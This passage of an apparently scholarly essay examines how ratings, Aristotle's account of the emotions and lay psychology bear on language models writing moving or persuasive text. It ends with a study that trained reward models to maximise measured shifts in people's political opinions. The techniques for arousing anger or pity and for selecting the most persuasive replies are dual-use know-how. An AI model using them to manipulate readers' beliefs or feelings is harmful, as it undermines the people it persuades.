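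Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models score well because they have learned a template people like. Their study shows that the template exists and that raters prefer the models' replies, but not that the template causes the preference. They call the study descriptive and did not design it to find the most effective template. One could test the explanation by checking whether human replies that fit the template score higher than those that don't, or by writing the same reply with and without the template and comparing the ratings. The researchers also could not rule out that some of the hired writers used AI. If some did, the true difference in style between people and models is larger than the measured difference.

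The people who wrote the posts did not rate the replies, and nobody measured whether a reply made anyone feel better. The raters also saw each post with a single reply, whereas someone who confides in the same chatbot every evening will see the template repeatedly. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect its predictable rhythm to become noticeable after several exchanges. A reward model trained on ratings of single replies will not learn to penalise that repetition, because each reply looks fine by itself.

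### Enjoyment and kitsch

Fiction raises a similar difficulty, because a reader can like a story for being predictable. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that language models produce kitsch, meaning work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. According to the paper, kitsch relies on emotions that nearly everyone shares, such as nostalgia or love of family, and presents them competently in a familiar form.

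The experiment used ten stories of about 500 words, chosen from the winners of a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story from the premise without seeing the original. In one of the human stories, a man called Tom sits on a park bench sipping from a hidden bottle. He remembers standing drunk in a playground and screaming for Bella while other parents scooped up their children and hurried away. In GPT-4o's version, Sam clutches a whiskey bottle and the stuffed lion of his dead five-year-old daughter, and the story ends with his faint resolve to honour her memory by changing.

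In the main study, 101 participants each read five pairs without knowing which story was whose. They picked one of four definitions of kitsch, then said which story in each pair was kitschier and which they had enjoyed more. In 67% of the preference ratings, participants enjoyed the model's story more. That majority was similar whichever definition people chose, but their judgements of kitsch were not:

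| Definition the participant chose | Ratings that called the model's story kitschier | Chance of enjoying the model's story more, if the human story seemed kitschier | The same chance, if the model's story seemed kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to read and understand | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Badly written or in poor taste | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
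| Quirky, with a niche appeal | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

When people who defined kitsch as bad writing called a story kitschier, they were close to saying that they disliked it. Those who defined it as easy reading tended to enjoy the story they found kitschier, although only 17 participants chose that definition. In an earlier pilot, 60 people judged kitsch without first agreeing on a definition, and their votes split almost evenly, with 50.7% going to the model's story. That average combined two groups that meant nearly opposite things by the word. Readers may disagree in a similar way about "moving", which one uses as praise and another as a warning about sentimentality.

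Klinge and colleagues never asked participants what they felt. Enjoyment is a poor substitute, because a reader might enjoy a story about a drunk father who terrifies a playground less than its rival precisely because it disturbed her more. Participants who answered the question about kitsch were judging the text, even when the question concerned emotion. They also answered every question straight after reading, so the results don't show which story they later remembered or wanted to reread.

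The way Klinge and colleagues generated the stories may have added to the sentimentality. GPT-4o's premise for Tom's story already named "heartbreaking guilt and despair", whereas the human author had let readers infer those feelings from the bottle and the playground. A writer who starts from that premise has good reason to spell the emotions out. Klinge and colleagues attribute much of the mass appeal to training on human preferences. This is plausible, but they tested one finished model and did not compare it with a version from before that training.

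### Scales for stories and models as judges

Researchers who want to know more than which story readers prefer ask them to score several qualities separately. HANNA, a set of rated stories that Chhun and colleagues published in 2022, uses six: relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Readers score empathy by how well they understood the characters' emotions, which is closer to rating the emotion a story expresses than the emotion they felt. The Psychological Depth Scale, from 2024, covers authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity and how far a story provokes emotion. The last is closer to what readers themselves feel.

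Scoring emotional impact separately from prose quality makes it harder to mistake smooth prose for emotional force. In their survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) recommend better measures of individual narrative attributes rather than any single benchmark of "narrative quality".

A single score for a whole story also doesn't capture the order in which readers feel things. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, score suspense and humour from 0 to 100 after each segment of a text. When they asked an ordinary model to continue a stand-up routine, it tended to put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas human comedians used some segments to set up the next joke. Rewarding each segment for how funny it is would encourage constant punchlines. Li and colleagues instead train a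 small model on human-written texts to predict how amused or tense a reader should be next. A larger model then writes six candidate segments, and the system keeps the one whose score is closest to the prediction.

A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, produces the scores by estimating how a typical reader would respond, so they are useful only if real readers agree with them. Ten native English speakers rated texts at the same points, and their average ratings broadly followed the model's. But when the model's scores for two points in a story differed by less than 10, they did not reliably predict which point readers would find more suspenseful or funny. Agreement was much better once the gap reached about 20.

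Li and colleagues then showed people a human continuation of a text and two generated ones, and asked which generated version better matched the rise and fall of the human one. They used only pairs that GPT-5.4-mini scored more than 20 points apart. The majority of five readers agreed with the model in 94 of 114 suspense comparisons (82.5%) and 91 of 126 humour comparisons (72.2%), where guessing would give about 50%. Readers split three to two in 32 of the suspense comparisons and 43 of the humour ones. When these were excluded, agreement rose to 91.5% and 78.3%.

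These results support using a model judge to reject a continuation that is clearly off target. They give much less support for using one to choose between two good drafts, because Li and colleagues left out the close cases. The same limit applies to their main finding, that steering brings the pattern of suspense or humour 12% to 35% closer to that of human texts. GPT-5.4-mini both picked the winner from each set of six candidates and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may reflect its errors. Li and colleagues did not run a full comparison of the methods with human readers because, they explain, readers disagree so much that reliable estimates would have been too expensive.

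### The same words from a person and from an AI

Emotional ratings depend on who readers think wrote the reply. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the AI's advantage disappeared when participants believed that an AI had answered them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that, in the same experiment, people felt equally heard by the AI and by a human when both replies were accurately labelled. The AI's better wording raised ratings about as much as its label lowered them.

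In the nine studies reported in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies labelled as written by either a person or an AI. AI wrote every reply, which isolated the effect of the label. Participants rated the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Karinshak and colleagues' vaccination experiment left it less clear whether a label does more than lower ratings.

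In one of the studies in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathic when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human had, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They rated advice labelled as coming from a human working with AI no higher than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. Both labels also lowered ratings of reliability, but they made no difference to how comprehensible people found the advice.

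Empathy for stories shows a similar pattern. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, telling readers who wrote each story widened the gap between human stories and those from the ChatGPT collection from 0.18 points to 0.49. The stories that ChatGPT based on participants' own stories lost their clear advantage over the human ones, averaging 4.02 against 3.93.

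There is some evidence against a large effect on how people feel. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also describes research in which people disclosed their feelings during a 25-minute conversation and benefited emotionally whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. Perhaps most of that benefit came from putting the feelings into words, so the partner's identity would matter less.

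High ratings also don't show whom people want to talk to. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* concludes that people still prefer human empathy, even though they sometimes rate AI empathy higher, and even when they would have to wait for a person. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most earlier experiments could not detect this preference because they assigned participants to a source instead of letting them choose.

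Leaving labels off does not avoid the problem, because raters form their own suspicions. Rubin and colleagues found that the more participants believed AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, the less empathy and support they saw in it. A contractor who spends the day rating chatbot replies has good reason to suspect AI. An unlabelled rating therefore reflects both the text and the rater's unrecorded guess about who wrote it.

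Comparing two replies removes the label's effect only if the label lowers both ratings equally. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't, because the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Suppose raters who assume a human author give a warm reply 4.2 and a practical one 4.0, and that knowing the author is an AI lowers those ratings by 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. Chatbot users, who know they are talking to an AI, would then prefer the practical reply by 3.9 to 3.8, but the reward model would have learned to favour the warm one. Chatbot developers should therefore tell raters that an AI wrote the replies. The charity should show its raters the letter as donors will receive it, including the signature.

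## Knowing what audiences believe about emotions and producing those emotions

Ratings help the charity choose between finished letters, but someone has to write the letters first. A fundraiser who wants donors to feel pity needs some idea of what causes it, and so does a language model, which has to get that idea from its training text. Teachers of public speaking in ancient Greece worked on this problem, and one of their answers is close to what psychologists find today when they ask people how emotions work.

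### The conditions for anger

Aristotle says in *Rhetoric* that a speaker who wants to make an audience angry must know three things: what state of mind angry people are in, whom they get angry with, and on what grounds. He wrote the book in the fourth century BC for people who had to speak in law courts and political assemblies, and Book II goes through the main emotions in this way. Emotions matter to a speaker because they change judgements. For example, jurors who feel friendly towards the accused think he did less wrong than hostile jurors do.

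Aristotle defines anger as an impulse, accompanied by pain, to take conspicuous revenge for a conspicuous and unjustified slight against oneself or one's friends. To slight people is to treat them as unimportant, through contempt, spite (thwarting their wishes without gaining anything by it) or insolence (shaming them for pleasure). Revenge has to seem possible, because nobody aims at what he thinks he can't attain. Looking forward to it makes anger partly pleasant. Anger is always directed at a particular person, such as Callias or Socrates, while hatred can also be directed at a group, such as thieves.

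He then works out who is prone to anger. People who are ill, poor, thirsty or in love anger easily, especially at someone who disregards their trouble. We get angrier with friends than with strangers, because we expect friends to treat us well. Mockery hurts most when it concerns a quality that we care about and suspect we lack, or when our rivals are watching. Even forgetting someone's name can anger them, since it suggests they weren't worth remembering.

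Suppose a campaign group wants the patients on a hospital's waiting list to be angry about the delay. Aristotle's definition of anger implies that the group's letter should name the manager responsible, because blaming an ageing population gives the patients nobody to be angry with. The letter should also show that he knew they were in pain and didn't think them worth a reply. It should work better on patients who are still waiting, and best on those whom the hospital had promised a date, because Aristotle thinks unexpected harm is especially painful.

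The manager can calm them by removing one of the conditions in the same definition. He can show that the delay was involuntary, since a slight is voluntary. He can admit his fault and apologise. He can also point out that he is on the same waiting list for an operation, because we stay calm towards those who treat themselves as they have treated us. He should not deny the delay. Aristotle remarks that denying the obvious is shameless, and that shamelessness towards people also slights them.

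Aristotle mostly doesn't explain how his definitions of the emotions help a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) reconstructs the method. The method assumes that what people feel varies with what they believe, so someone who thinks she has suffered an undeserved slight will, other things being equal, become angry. A speaker who knows the definition of anger can deduce the conditions for it, look for features of the case that meet them, and point those features out to the audience.

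### Pity for the grandmother

Pity, in Aristotle's definition, is pain at the sight of a destructive or painful evil that befalls someone who doesn't deserve it, and that we might expect to befall ourselves or a friend soon. For the charity's letter about the grandmother with cataracts, that gives four conditions:

| Condition for pity | What the letter could supply | What would prevent pity |
|---|---|---|
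| The evil is painful or destructive | What she can no longer do because she can't see | A cheerful account of how well she manages |
| She doesn't deserve it | Signs of her good character | A reader who thinks nobody is good, and so that everybody deserves misfortune |
| It could happen to the reader or someone close | Details in which she resembles the reader or the reader's mother | A reader who feels safe from every misfortune, or one so ruined that nothing worse can happen |
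| It seems near | A scene from last week, or one about to take place | A blindness that surgeons cured years ago |

Draft A fits this definition badly. In it, the grandmother sees her grandson's face after surgery, which is a reason for joy. A letter meant to arouse pity would work better if it ended on the evening before the operation, while she is still blind. Whether pity or joy brings in more donations is a separate question.

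The same letter also won't move everyone on the mailing list to pity. Aristotle expects pity from people who have been through a misfortune and escaped it, from the elderly, and from anyone with living parents, children or a wife. But he says misfortune that comes too close produces terror instead. His example is Amasis, who did not weep when he saw his son led to death but did weep when he saw a friend begging. A reader whose mother recovered her sight last year would pity the grandmother, while one whose mother is going blind now might be too frightened to.

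Distance in time also weakens pity, so Aristotle says that speakers excite it especially well when they use gestures, tone and dress to put a disaster before our eyes. The clothes of someone who has suffered and the words of the dying have a similar effect. *‘Bringing-before-the-eyes’*, an article on this technique, describes it as conveying a vivid image that can arouse emotion in the listener. A letter can do this without gestures, for example by mentioning the photograph that the grandmother holds close to her face.

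Aristotle recommends using indignation and envy to neutralise an opponent's appeal to pity. Indignation is pain at undeserved good fortune, and envy is pain at the good fortune of people like ourselves. If readers learn that the grandmother's family has just become rich and could easily have paid for the surgery, some will stop pitying her, and Aristotle would expect more resentment than if the family had always been rich.

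These techniques sound manipulative, and Aristotle seems to have worried about that too. In his opening chapter he complains that arousing anger or pity in a juror is like bending a ruler before using it, yet in the next he accepts emotion as a proper means of persuasion. Scholars have tried to explain the contradiction by proposing different authors, an inept editor or a change of mind. In *Passions and Persuasion in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, Jamie Dow, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, offers a simpler explanation, which a review of the book calls original. He argues that Aristotle was objecting to the stock passages in earlier handbooks, which a speaker could insert into any speech to make jurors weep, and that Aristotle considered emotion legitimate when it arises from the facts of the case.

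Relevance is therefore the test. *The Emotions’ Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle’s Rhetoric (2010)* gives the example of a picture of a starving child, which can lead people to consider something they would otherwise have ignored. The grandmother's blindness also passes, because the donation would cure it. But a relevant appeal can still be dishonest, because the method requires only that readers think the four conditions hold, and they can think so about an invented grandmother.

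### Common opinion or a theory of emotion

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle believed his own definitions of the emotions. Some read Book II of the *Rhetoric* as his theory of the emotions. Others think he was collecting *endoxa*, reputable opinions accepted by everyone, most people or experts. Gancz (2016), in *Book Reviews*, leans towards the second reading. He points out that Aristotle did not write the *Rhetoric* as a scientific work on emotion, so the definitions may include only what speakers needed to learn.

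Accepted opinions are enough for the rest of a speaker's work. According to *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric* (Dow, 2014), the speaker needs plausible starting points for the listeners' deliberations rather than knowledge of the truth. If jurors already accept that a rich man has no reason to steal, a lawyer can build on that premise whether or not it's true.

To persuade an audience by argument, a speaker needs them to accept the premise, but to make them angry, the speaker needs to be right about what angers them. Jurors might all agree that insults cause anger and still feel none when they hear an insult described. Common opinion about emotions is therefore useful here only as far as it is accurate. It is probably fairly accurate about familiar emotions, since people have a lifetime of practice in provoking and calming one another, but it is less reliable where people seldom find out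 that they were wrong. Its accuracy also matters for a language model, because the model's training text contains people's beliefs about emotions far more often than measurements of them.

### Whether emotion needs belief

Scholars also disagree about whether an audience must believe a speaker's account to be moved by it. Martha Nussbaum and William Fortenbaugh hold that for Aristotle emotion rests on belief, so a frightened person believes that something harmful is coming. Others hold that an appearance is enough. Aristotle's word for this is *phantasia*, which covers imagination and the way things strike us. Cooper (1999) argues in *Reason and Emotion* that a remark can strike someone as insulting, and make her angry, even if she knows there is no good reason to take it that way.

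Both sides find support in the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Judgemental and Non-Judgemental Accounts of Aristotelian Emotions* notes that Aristotle defines fear as a pain that comes from the *phantasia* of a coming evil, and that his definition of anger mentions an "apparent" slight. Those who think emotions require beliefs reply that the Greek for "apparent" can also mean "conspicuous", or can refer to what someone takes to be a slight. It is harder for them to explain why Aristotle credits animals with emotions, since on his account animals lack the reason that belief requires. Small children raise the same difficulty.

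In *Feeling Fantastic*, Dow (2009) took belief's side and rejected the claim that mere appearance is enough. In *Feeling Fantastic Again*, Dow (2014) writes that he has changed his mind about the role of *phantasia* and defends a compromise. He now thinks that appearance supplies the content of an emotion, but that the person who feels it also affirms that things are as they appear. Someone who pities the grandmother affirms that she is suffering undeservedly, whereas someone who knows that the sun is huge doesn't affirm that it is about a foot across, even though it looks that way.

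This affirmation also explains how an emotion could be a reason for a verdict. Gancz summarises Dow's example of a juror who hears evidence that Smith is dangerous, feels afraid of him and concludes that he committed an assault. Fear that rests on the evidence passes some of the evidence's support on to the conclusion, but it can't do this if the juror regards the danger as a mere appearance.

Recalcitrant emotions, such as the fear of a spider that one knows to be harmless, are the difficult cases. On Dow's reading, Aristotle thinks adults hardly ever keep feeling an emotion whose basis they wholly reject. Gancz objects that Aristotle himself gives examples of people who feel an emotion without believing its basis. The evidence may not favour one answer for every emotion. Gancz adds that friendly feeling seems to need belief even if fear doesn't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy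 suggests that the same kind of fear might come from a vivid image in one person and a considered judgement in another.

The answer affects what the charity can write. If pity requires belief, readers must think the grandmother exists, and a footnote calling her story "illustrative" should end their pity. If an appearance is enough, a vivid story will move them despite the footnote. People cry over characters they know to be fictional, which suggests that an appearance can at least produce the feeling, though the feeling may not lead them to give money.

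Scholars also disagree about how modern Aristotle's view of the emotions is. *The Emotions’ Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle’s Rhetoric* credits him with the first clearly cognitive account, in which emotions depend on what people think. Pott, in *Emotions, Phantasia and Feeling in Aristotle’s Rhetoric*, calls that claim one-sided and argues that Aristotle's discussions differ markedly from contemporary cognitive theories. His account does resemble modern psychology, but one shouldn't attribute all of modern psychology to him.

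### Two ancient rivals

Plato, Aristotle's teacher, thought a speaker needed more than accepted opinions. In the dialogue *Phaedrus*, his Socrates compares the speaker to a doctor, who has to understand bodies and not just have a list of drugs. Similarly, a speaker has to know the kinds of soul, the kinds of speech, and which speech affects which soul and why. He must also recognise which kind of soul an actual person has. Dow adds that Plato's expert needs to know the truth about his subject, so that he can control whether the audience's convictions are true.

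Aristotle provides some of the knowledge Plato asked for in several chapters on how audiences differ by age and fortune. He writes that the young pity readily because they overestimate how good people are, and so can't believe that someone who suffers deserves it. He also writes that older people are not generous, because they have learned that money is hard to get and easy to lose. A fundraiser might find this useful, but these are rough descriptions of groups, and Plato asked for knowledge that would fit the individual.

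The Roman orators taught that a speaker must feel an emotion to produce it in an audience. In Cicero's *On the Orator*, from 55 BC, Antonius recalls defending an old general, Manius Aquillius, whose tunic he tore open to show the jury his scars. He says he could not have moved the jurors to pity without first feeling it himself. Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the following century, agrees and explains how a speaker can rouse the emotion in himself. He tells the speaker to picture the crime, with the murderer leaping out and the victim turning pale, until the images stir him. The speaker will then describe the scene so vividly that the audience seem to see it too.

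Cicero's claim is plausible for a speaker in court, whose voice and face show what he feels, but weaker for a letter. Much of the benefit of Quintilian's exercise may come from the details it produces, which a writer could find without being moved. If language models feel nothing, then any text they write that makes a reader cry is a counterexample to the strict Roman view that a writer must feel an emotion to produce it in others. A milder version is more plausible, because readers care whether a writer shares their feelings, as Rubin and colleagues found when they labelled the same AI-written replies as human or artificial.

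### What people believe causes emotions

In psychology, a lay theory of emotion is a set of ordinary people's beliefs about what causes emotions and what emotions lead people to do. Ong, Zaki and Goodman studied one experimentally in *Affective cognition* (2015). Their participants watched a character spin a wheel with several prizes on it and judged how he felt about the result. Their judgements depended on both the amount he won and how it compared with what he could have expected. For example, a $60 win is $20 above average on a wheel whose three equal sections pay $20, $40 and $60, but $40 below average on one whose sections pay $60, $100 and $140. People expect him to be happier with the first win.

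The participants could also combine the result with other clues, such as the character's face. The researchers described this with a rule from probability theory:

P(emotion | result, face) ∝ P(face | emotion) × P(emotion | result)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that, based on the result alone, there is an 80% chance he is disappointed and a 20% chance he is pleased, and that a pleased man is four times as likely to smile as a disappointed one. If he smiles, the two emotions become equally likely, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. People's judgements came close to the rule's predictions.

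Emotions also depend on what a person wants, which observers usually have to guess. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan et al., 2023) studied this using a television game in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, the thief takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The paper's computer model infers from a player's choice what the player probably cares about, such as money, fairness or reputation. It then uses those goals and the outcome to predict twenty emotions. A player who split and got nothing should be angry and disappointed, while one who stole from a trusting partner might be both pleased and embarrassed. The model matched observers' judgements better than a version without the players' social motives.

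Aristotle similarly starts from a person's situation and desires, asks how she would interpret an event, and derives her emotion from that interpretation. Both studies measure what observers expect someone to feel, and these expectations alone don't show what the man at the wheel felt.

People systematically mispredict even their own emotions. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have shown in many experiments that people overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, an error called the impact bias. In their 1998 study with colleagues, university teachers predicted that being refused a permanent post would make them unhappy for years, but teachers who had been refused one were not significantly less happy than those who had got one. Wilson and Gilbert argue that this bias arises mainly because people forget how much else will be going on in their lives and overlook how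 good they are at making sense of a disappointment.

The size of the bias is disputed. Levine and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and artifact* that researchers had partly created it with their questions. People answer about the loss when asked beforehand how they will feel if their candidate loses, but about their whole day when asked afterwards how they feel in general. When the wording made clear that both questions concerned the event, people predicted the intensity of their feelings much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. On either view, people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad but are less reliable at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

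### What language models have learned

Models can reproduce many of these beliefs. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated for emotion. Each model was run twenty times, as if it were twenty participants, with instructions like those in the original studies. GPT-4o's average ratings of words for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust correlated with people's at .89 to .93. A correlation of .9 means the two sets of ratings share about 81% of their variation.

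Agreement was weaker for arousal, which is how stirred up or calm something makes people feel, with correlations from .59 to .81. The models' ratings of each item also varied less than people's did, which is unsurprising because twenty runs of one model don't differ in upbringing or experience as people do. A model may therefore correctly rate "dog" as pleasant on average but fail to account for the readers whom the word frightens. The word lists and their ratings are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. Rating a single word also doesn't show that a model understands what causes the emotion.

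*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi et al., 2024) tested 567 people and several models on 1,280 scenarios that varied a character's goals, what happened and how the character interpreted it. Participants and models had to infer one part from the others, for example the emotion from the outcome or the outcome from the facial expression. The models agreed with the most common human answer about as often as people did, and sometimes more often. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81% correct on five standard tests of emotional intelligence, against 56% for the people in the tests' original samples.

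Those percentages depend on what counts as correct. One of the five tests, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, takes its answers from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from how people evaluate events. A high score therefore shows that a model knows the theory well, but not that the person in the question would feel what the answer key expects.

For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The patterns also responded to situations that nobody had described in emotional terms. When a user reported taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" grew weaker. Artificially strengthening a pattern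 changed the model's behaviour, so the patterns help produce its answers. This is evidence that the model has something like a lay theory of emotion and uses it. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything, and the experiments did not measure how readers felt.

### From predicting an emotion to causing it

A model that can predict readers' emotions should also be able to produce them to some extent. If it can tell which of two letters readers will find sadder, it can write several drafts and keep the one it judges saddest, a method called best-of-k selection. How much this helps depends on how small a difference the model can judge. Li and colleagues' results on suspense suggest that good drafts by one model tend to differ by less than a model judge can reliably detect.

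*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory more directly. Before replying, the model identifies the facts of the situation and the user's needs, infers from these how the user is evaluating events and therefore what the user feels, and then chooses a strategy. Prompting a small model, Qwen3-8B, to follow these steps raised its score for empathic appropriateness from 3.84 to 4.10 in everyday emotional conversations and from 3.57 to 4.01 in medical ones. The score barely changed in discussions of academic peer reviews (3.83 to 3.82). After further training, the scores were 4.92, 4.59 and 3.95 respectively.

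So explicit reasoning about causes seems to help where feelings are central to the conversation. But the user in these conversations was simulated, which matters more here than it would in a test of arithmetic. During training, the model also predicted how each reply would change the user's needs, evaluations and emotions, and a second model rewarded the predictions it rated as plausible. If both models have learned the same mistaken belief about emotion, the second will reward predictions based on it, and training will strengthen the mistake.

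The popular belief that venting anger gets rid of it is mistaken in this way. In *Does venting anger feed or extinguish the flame?* (2002), the psychologist Brad Bushman studied students whose work had just been insulted. Those who hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who insulted them ended up angrier than those who sat quietly. If a chatbot tells a furious user to vent, raters, simulated users and the user may all find the advice sensible, even though it could make the user angrier.

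Dunn and Ashton-James (2008), in *On emotional innumeracy*, asked some people to predict how they would feel on learning of a disaster and measured how others felt when they did learn of it. The more deaths there were, the worse people predicted they would feel, but the number hardly affected how people actually felt. A model that had learned only what people predict would add more victims to the charity's letter, and a rater asked to imagine a typical reader would probably approve.

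A correct theory of emotions can still fail with a particular reader. The woman whose sister has stopped speaking to her may want an apology or may want to be told she can stop trying, and a reply that would comfort her in one case would hurt her in the other. Plato says a speaker must recognise the soul in front of him, which is hard to do from one message but easier in a conversation, where the model can ask the reader what she wants.

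Some readers also notice what the writer is doing. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) argues that people learn how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them, and that recognising a tactic changes how they respond to it. Aristotle's definitions help explain why, because the reader judges the attempt along with the rest of the situation. He defines kindness as help given for the other person's sake and not for the helper's own advantage, so gratitude fades once we see that the helper wanted something in return. He also counts extravagant sympathy, shown in front of a grieving person, as the mark of a flatterer. A chatbot may correctly predict that sympathy comforts people, but if it opens every reply by saying how deeply sorry it is, it may comfort them less each time.

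Noticing an attempt to produce an emotion doesn't spoil every emotion equally. People cry at a play even though they know the author means to make them cry. A warning about a gas leak frightens people who can see that it was written to frighten them, as long as they believe there is a leak. Pity for the grandmother could also survive, since she really is blind, even if a fundraiser chose to describe it. The pity is less likely to last if the reader suspects that the charity exaggerated. The reader may then decide that the charity takes her for a fool, which is a form of contempt and meets all the conditions for anger.

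## Training on measured persuasion

Ratings and theories of emotion both depend on somebody's judgement about what moves readers. A developer can avoid that by asking people for their opinion on an issue before and after they read a text, and training a model on the difference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of this approach in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, they had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues. *Science* published a version later that year, titled *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, with the same totals and headline results.

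### Measuring the effect of a conversation

Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Those in the treatment groups then exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

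Talking with a model changed people's opinions more than reading a message it wrote. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 percentage points further than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. These are gains of 41% and 52%, so the messages alone must have moved opinion by about seven points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that messages which encouraged interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, but that study was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

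Some participants may have reported a change only out of politeness. But 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later, which politeness alone is unlikely to explain. Politeness also biases comparisons between two persuasive models less than comparisons with the control group, because participants talking to either persuasive model can see which position it supports.

### A reward model for changes of opinion

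Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. It predicts from a partial conversation how far the person's self-reported opinion will change, whereas the charity's reward model predicts which of two letters a rater would choose.

The later experiments used best-of-k selection at every turn of the conversation. The persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

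Suppose a woman opposes a rise in fuel duty because she drives to work. One candidate reply gives figures on air pollution, another tells the story of a child with asthma, and a third asks whether she could take a bus. If the reward model predicts changes of 5, 4 and 6 points, the system sends the question. The question probably won't change her mind by itself, but it can still score highest if similar questions tended to appear in conversations that ended with large changes.

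Participants reported their opinions only before and after the whole conversation, so the data don't show which replies changed their minds. The reward model might therefore learn to give high scores to replies that are common in successful conversations but don't help persuade people. For example, a persuading model may thank people for being open-minded mostly when they have already begun to agree.

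Ratings can depend on how easily a person is persuaded, but this weakness matters less here because all the candidates answer the same person at the same moment. If she is easy to persuade, every candidate's score should rise, leaving the choice between them unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't have to rely on the reward model's predictions, because they randomly assigned new participants to conversations with or without it and measured their opinions too.

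### Selecting replies worked better than imitation

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues prepared four versions each of two open-source models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 405 billion parameters. The first version had ordinary training for conversation, the second added the reward model, the third had supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, and the fourth combined both methods. The reward model added 2.32 percentage points on average. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not significantly different from zero. There was no sign that either method made the other more effective.

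Imitation may have done so little because success depends on both the participant and the text. If two people have nearly identical conversations and one moves by 30 points while the other doesn't move at all, only the first conversation is likely to enter the training set. The model then copies everything in it, including whatever made no difference. The reward model learned from six times as many conversations, and presumably from failures too, so it had a better chance of learning what separates a good reply from a bad one.

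The reward model helped commercial models less. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The average, weighted by precision, is 0.63 points, with the third experiment counting for about four fifths of it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial training makes a model's replies more alike, which leaves the reward model fewer differences to choose between. The candidate replies in each set also came from the same prompt, so if the prompt called for stories, the reward model could only pick the best story. They expect choosing among replies to different prompts to work better.

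Using a reward model to choose its replies raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the Llama achieved little, and the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg nonetheless says in a University of Oxford announcement that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". Anyone who wanted to match the smaller Llama's result without a large company's model would need their own equally good reward model, and probably tens of thousands of conversations with people to train it on.

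The other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested put these gains in proportion:

| What changed | Average gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Reward model, open-source models | +2.32 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.59 |
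| Reward model, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.43 |
| Imitation of successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |

The two versions of GPT-4o probably had about the same pretraining, so the largest gain in the table seems to come from later training that OpenAI has not described. That gain is larger than the 3.19 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The personal information included the participant's stated opinion and reasons, age, gender and party, and each method of using it added at most one point.

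### Facts and evidence

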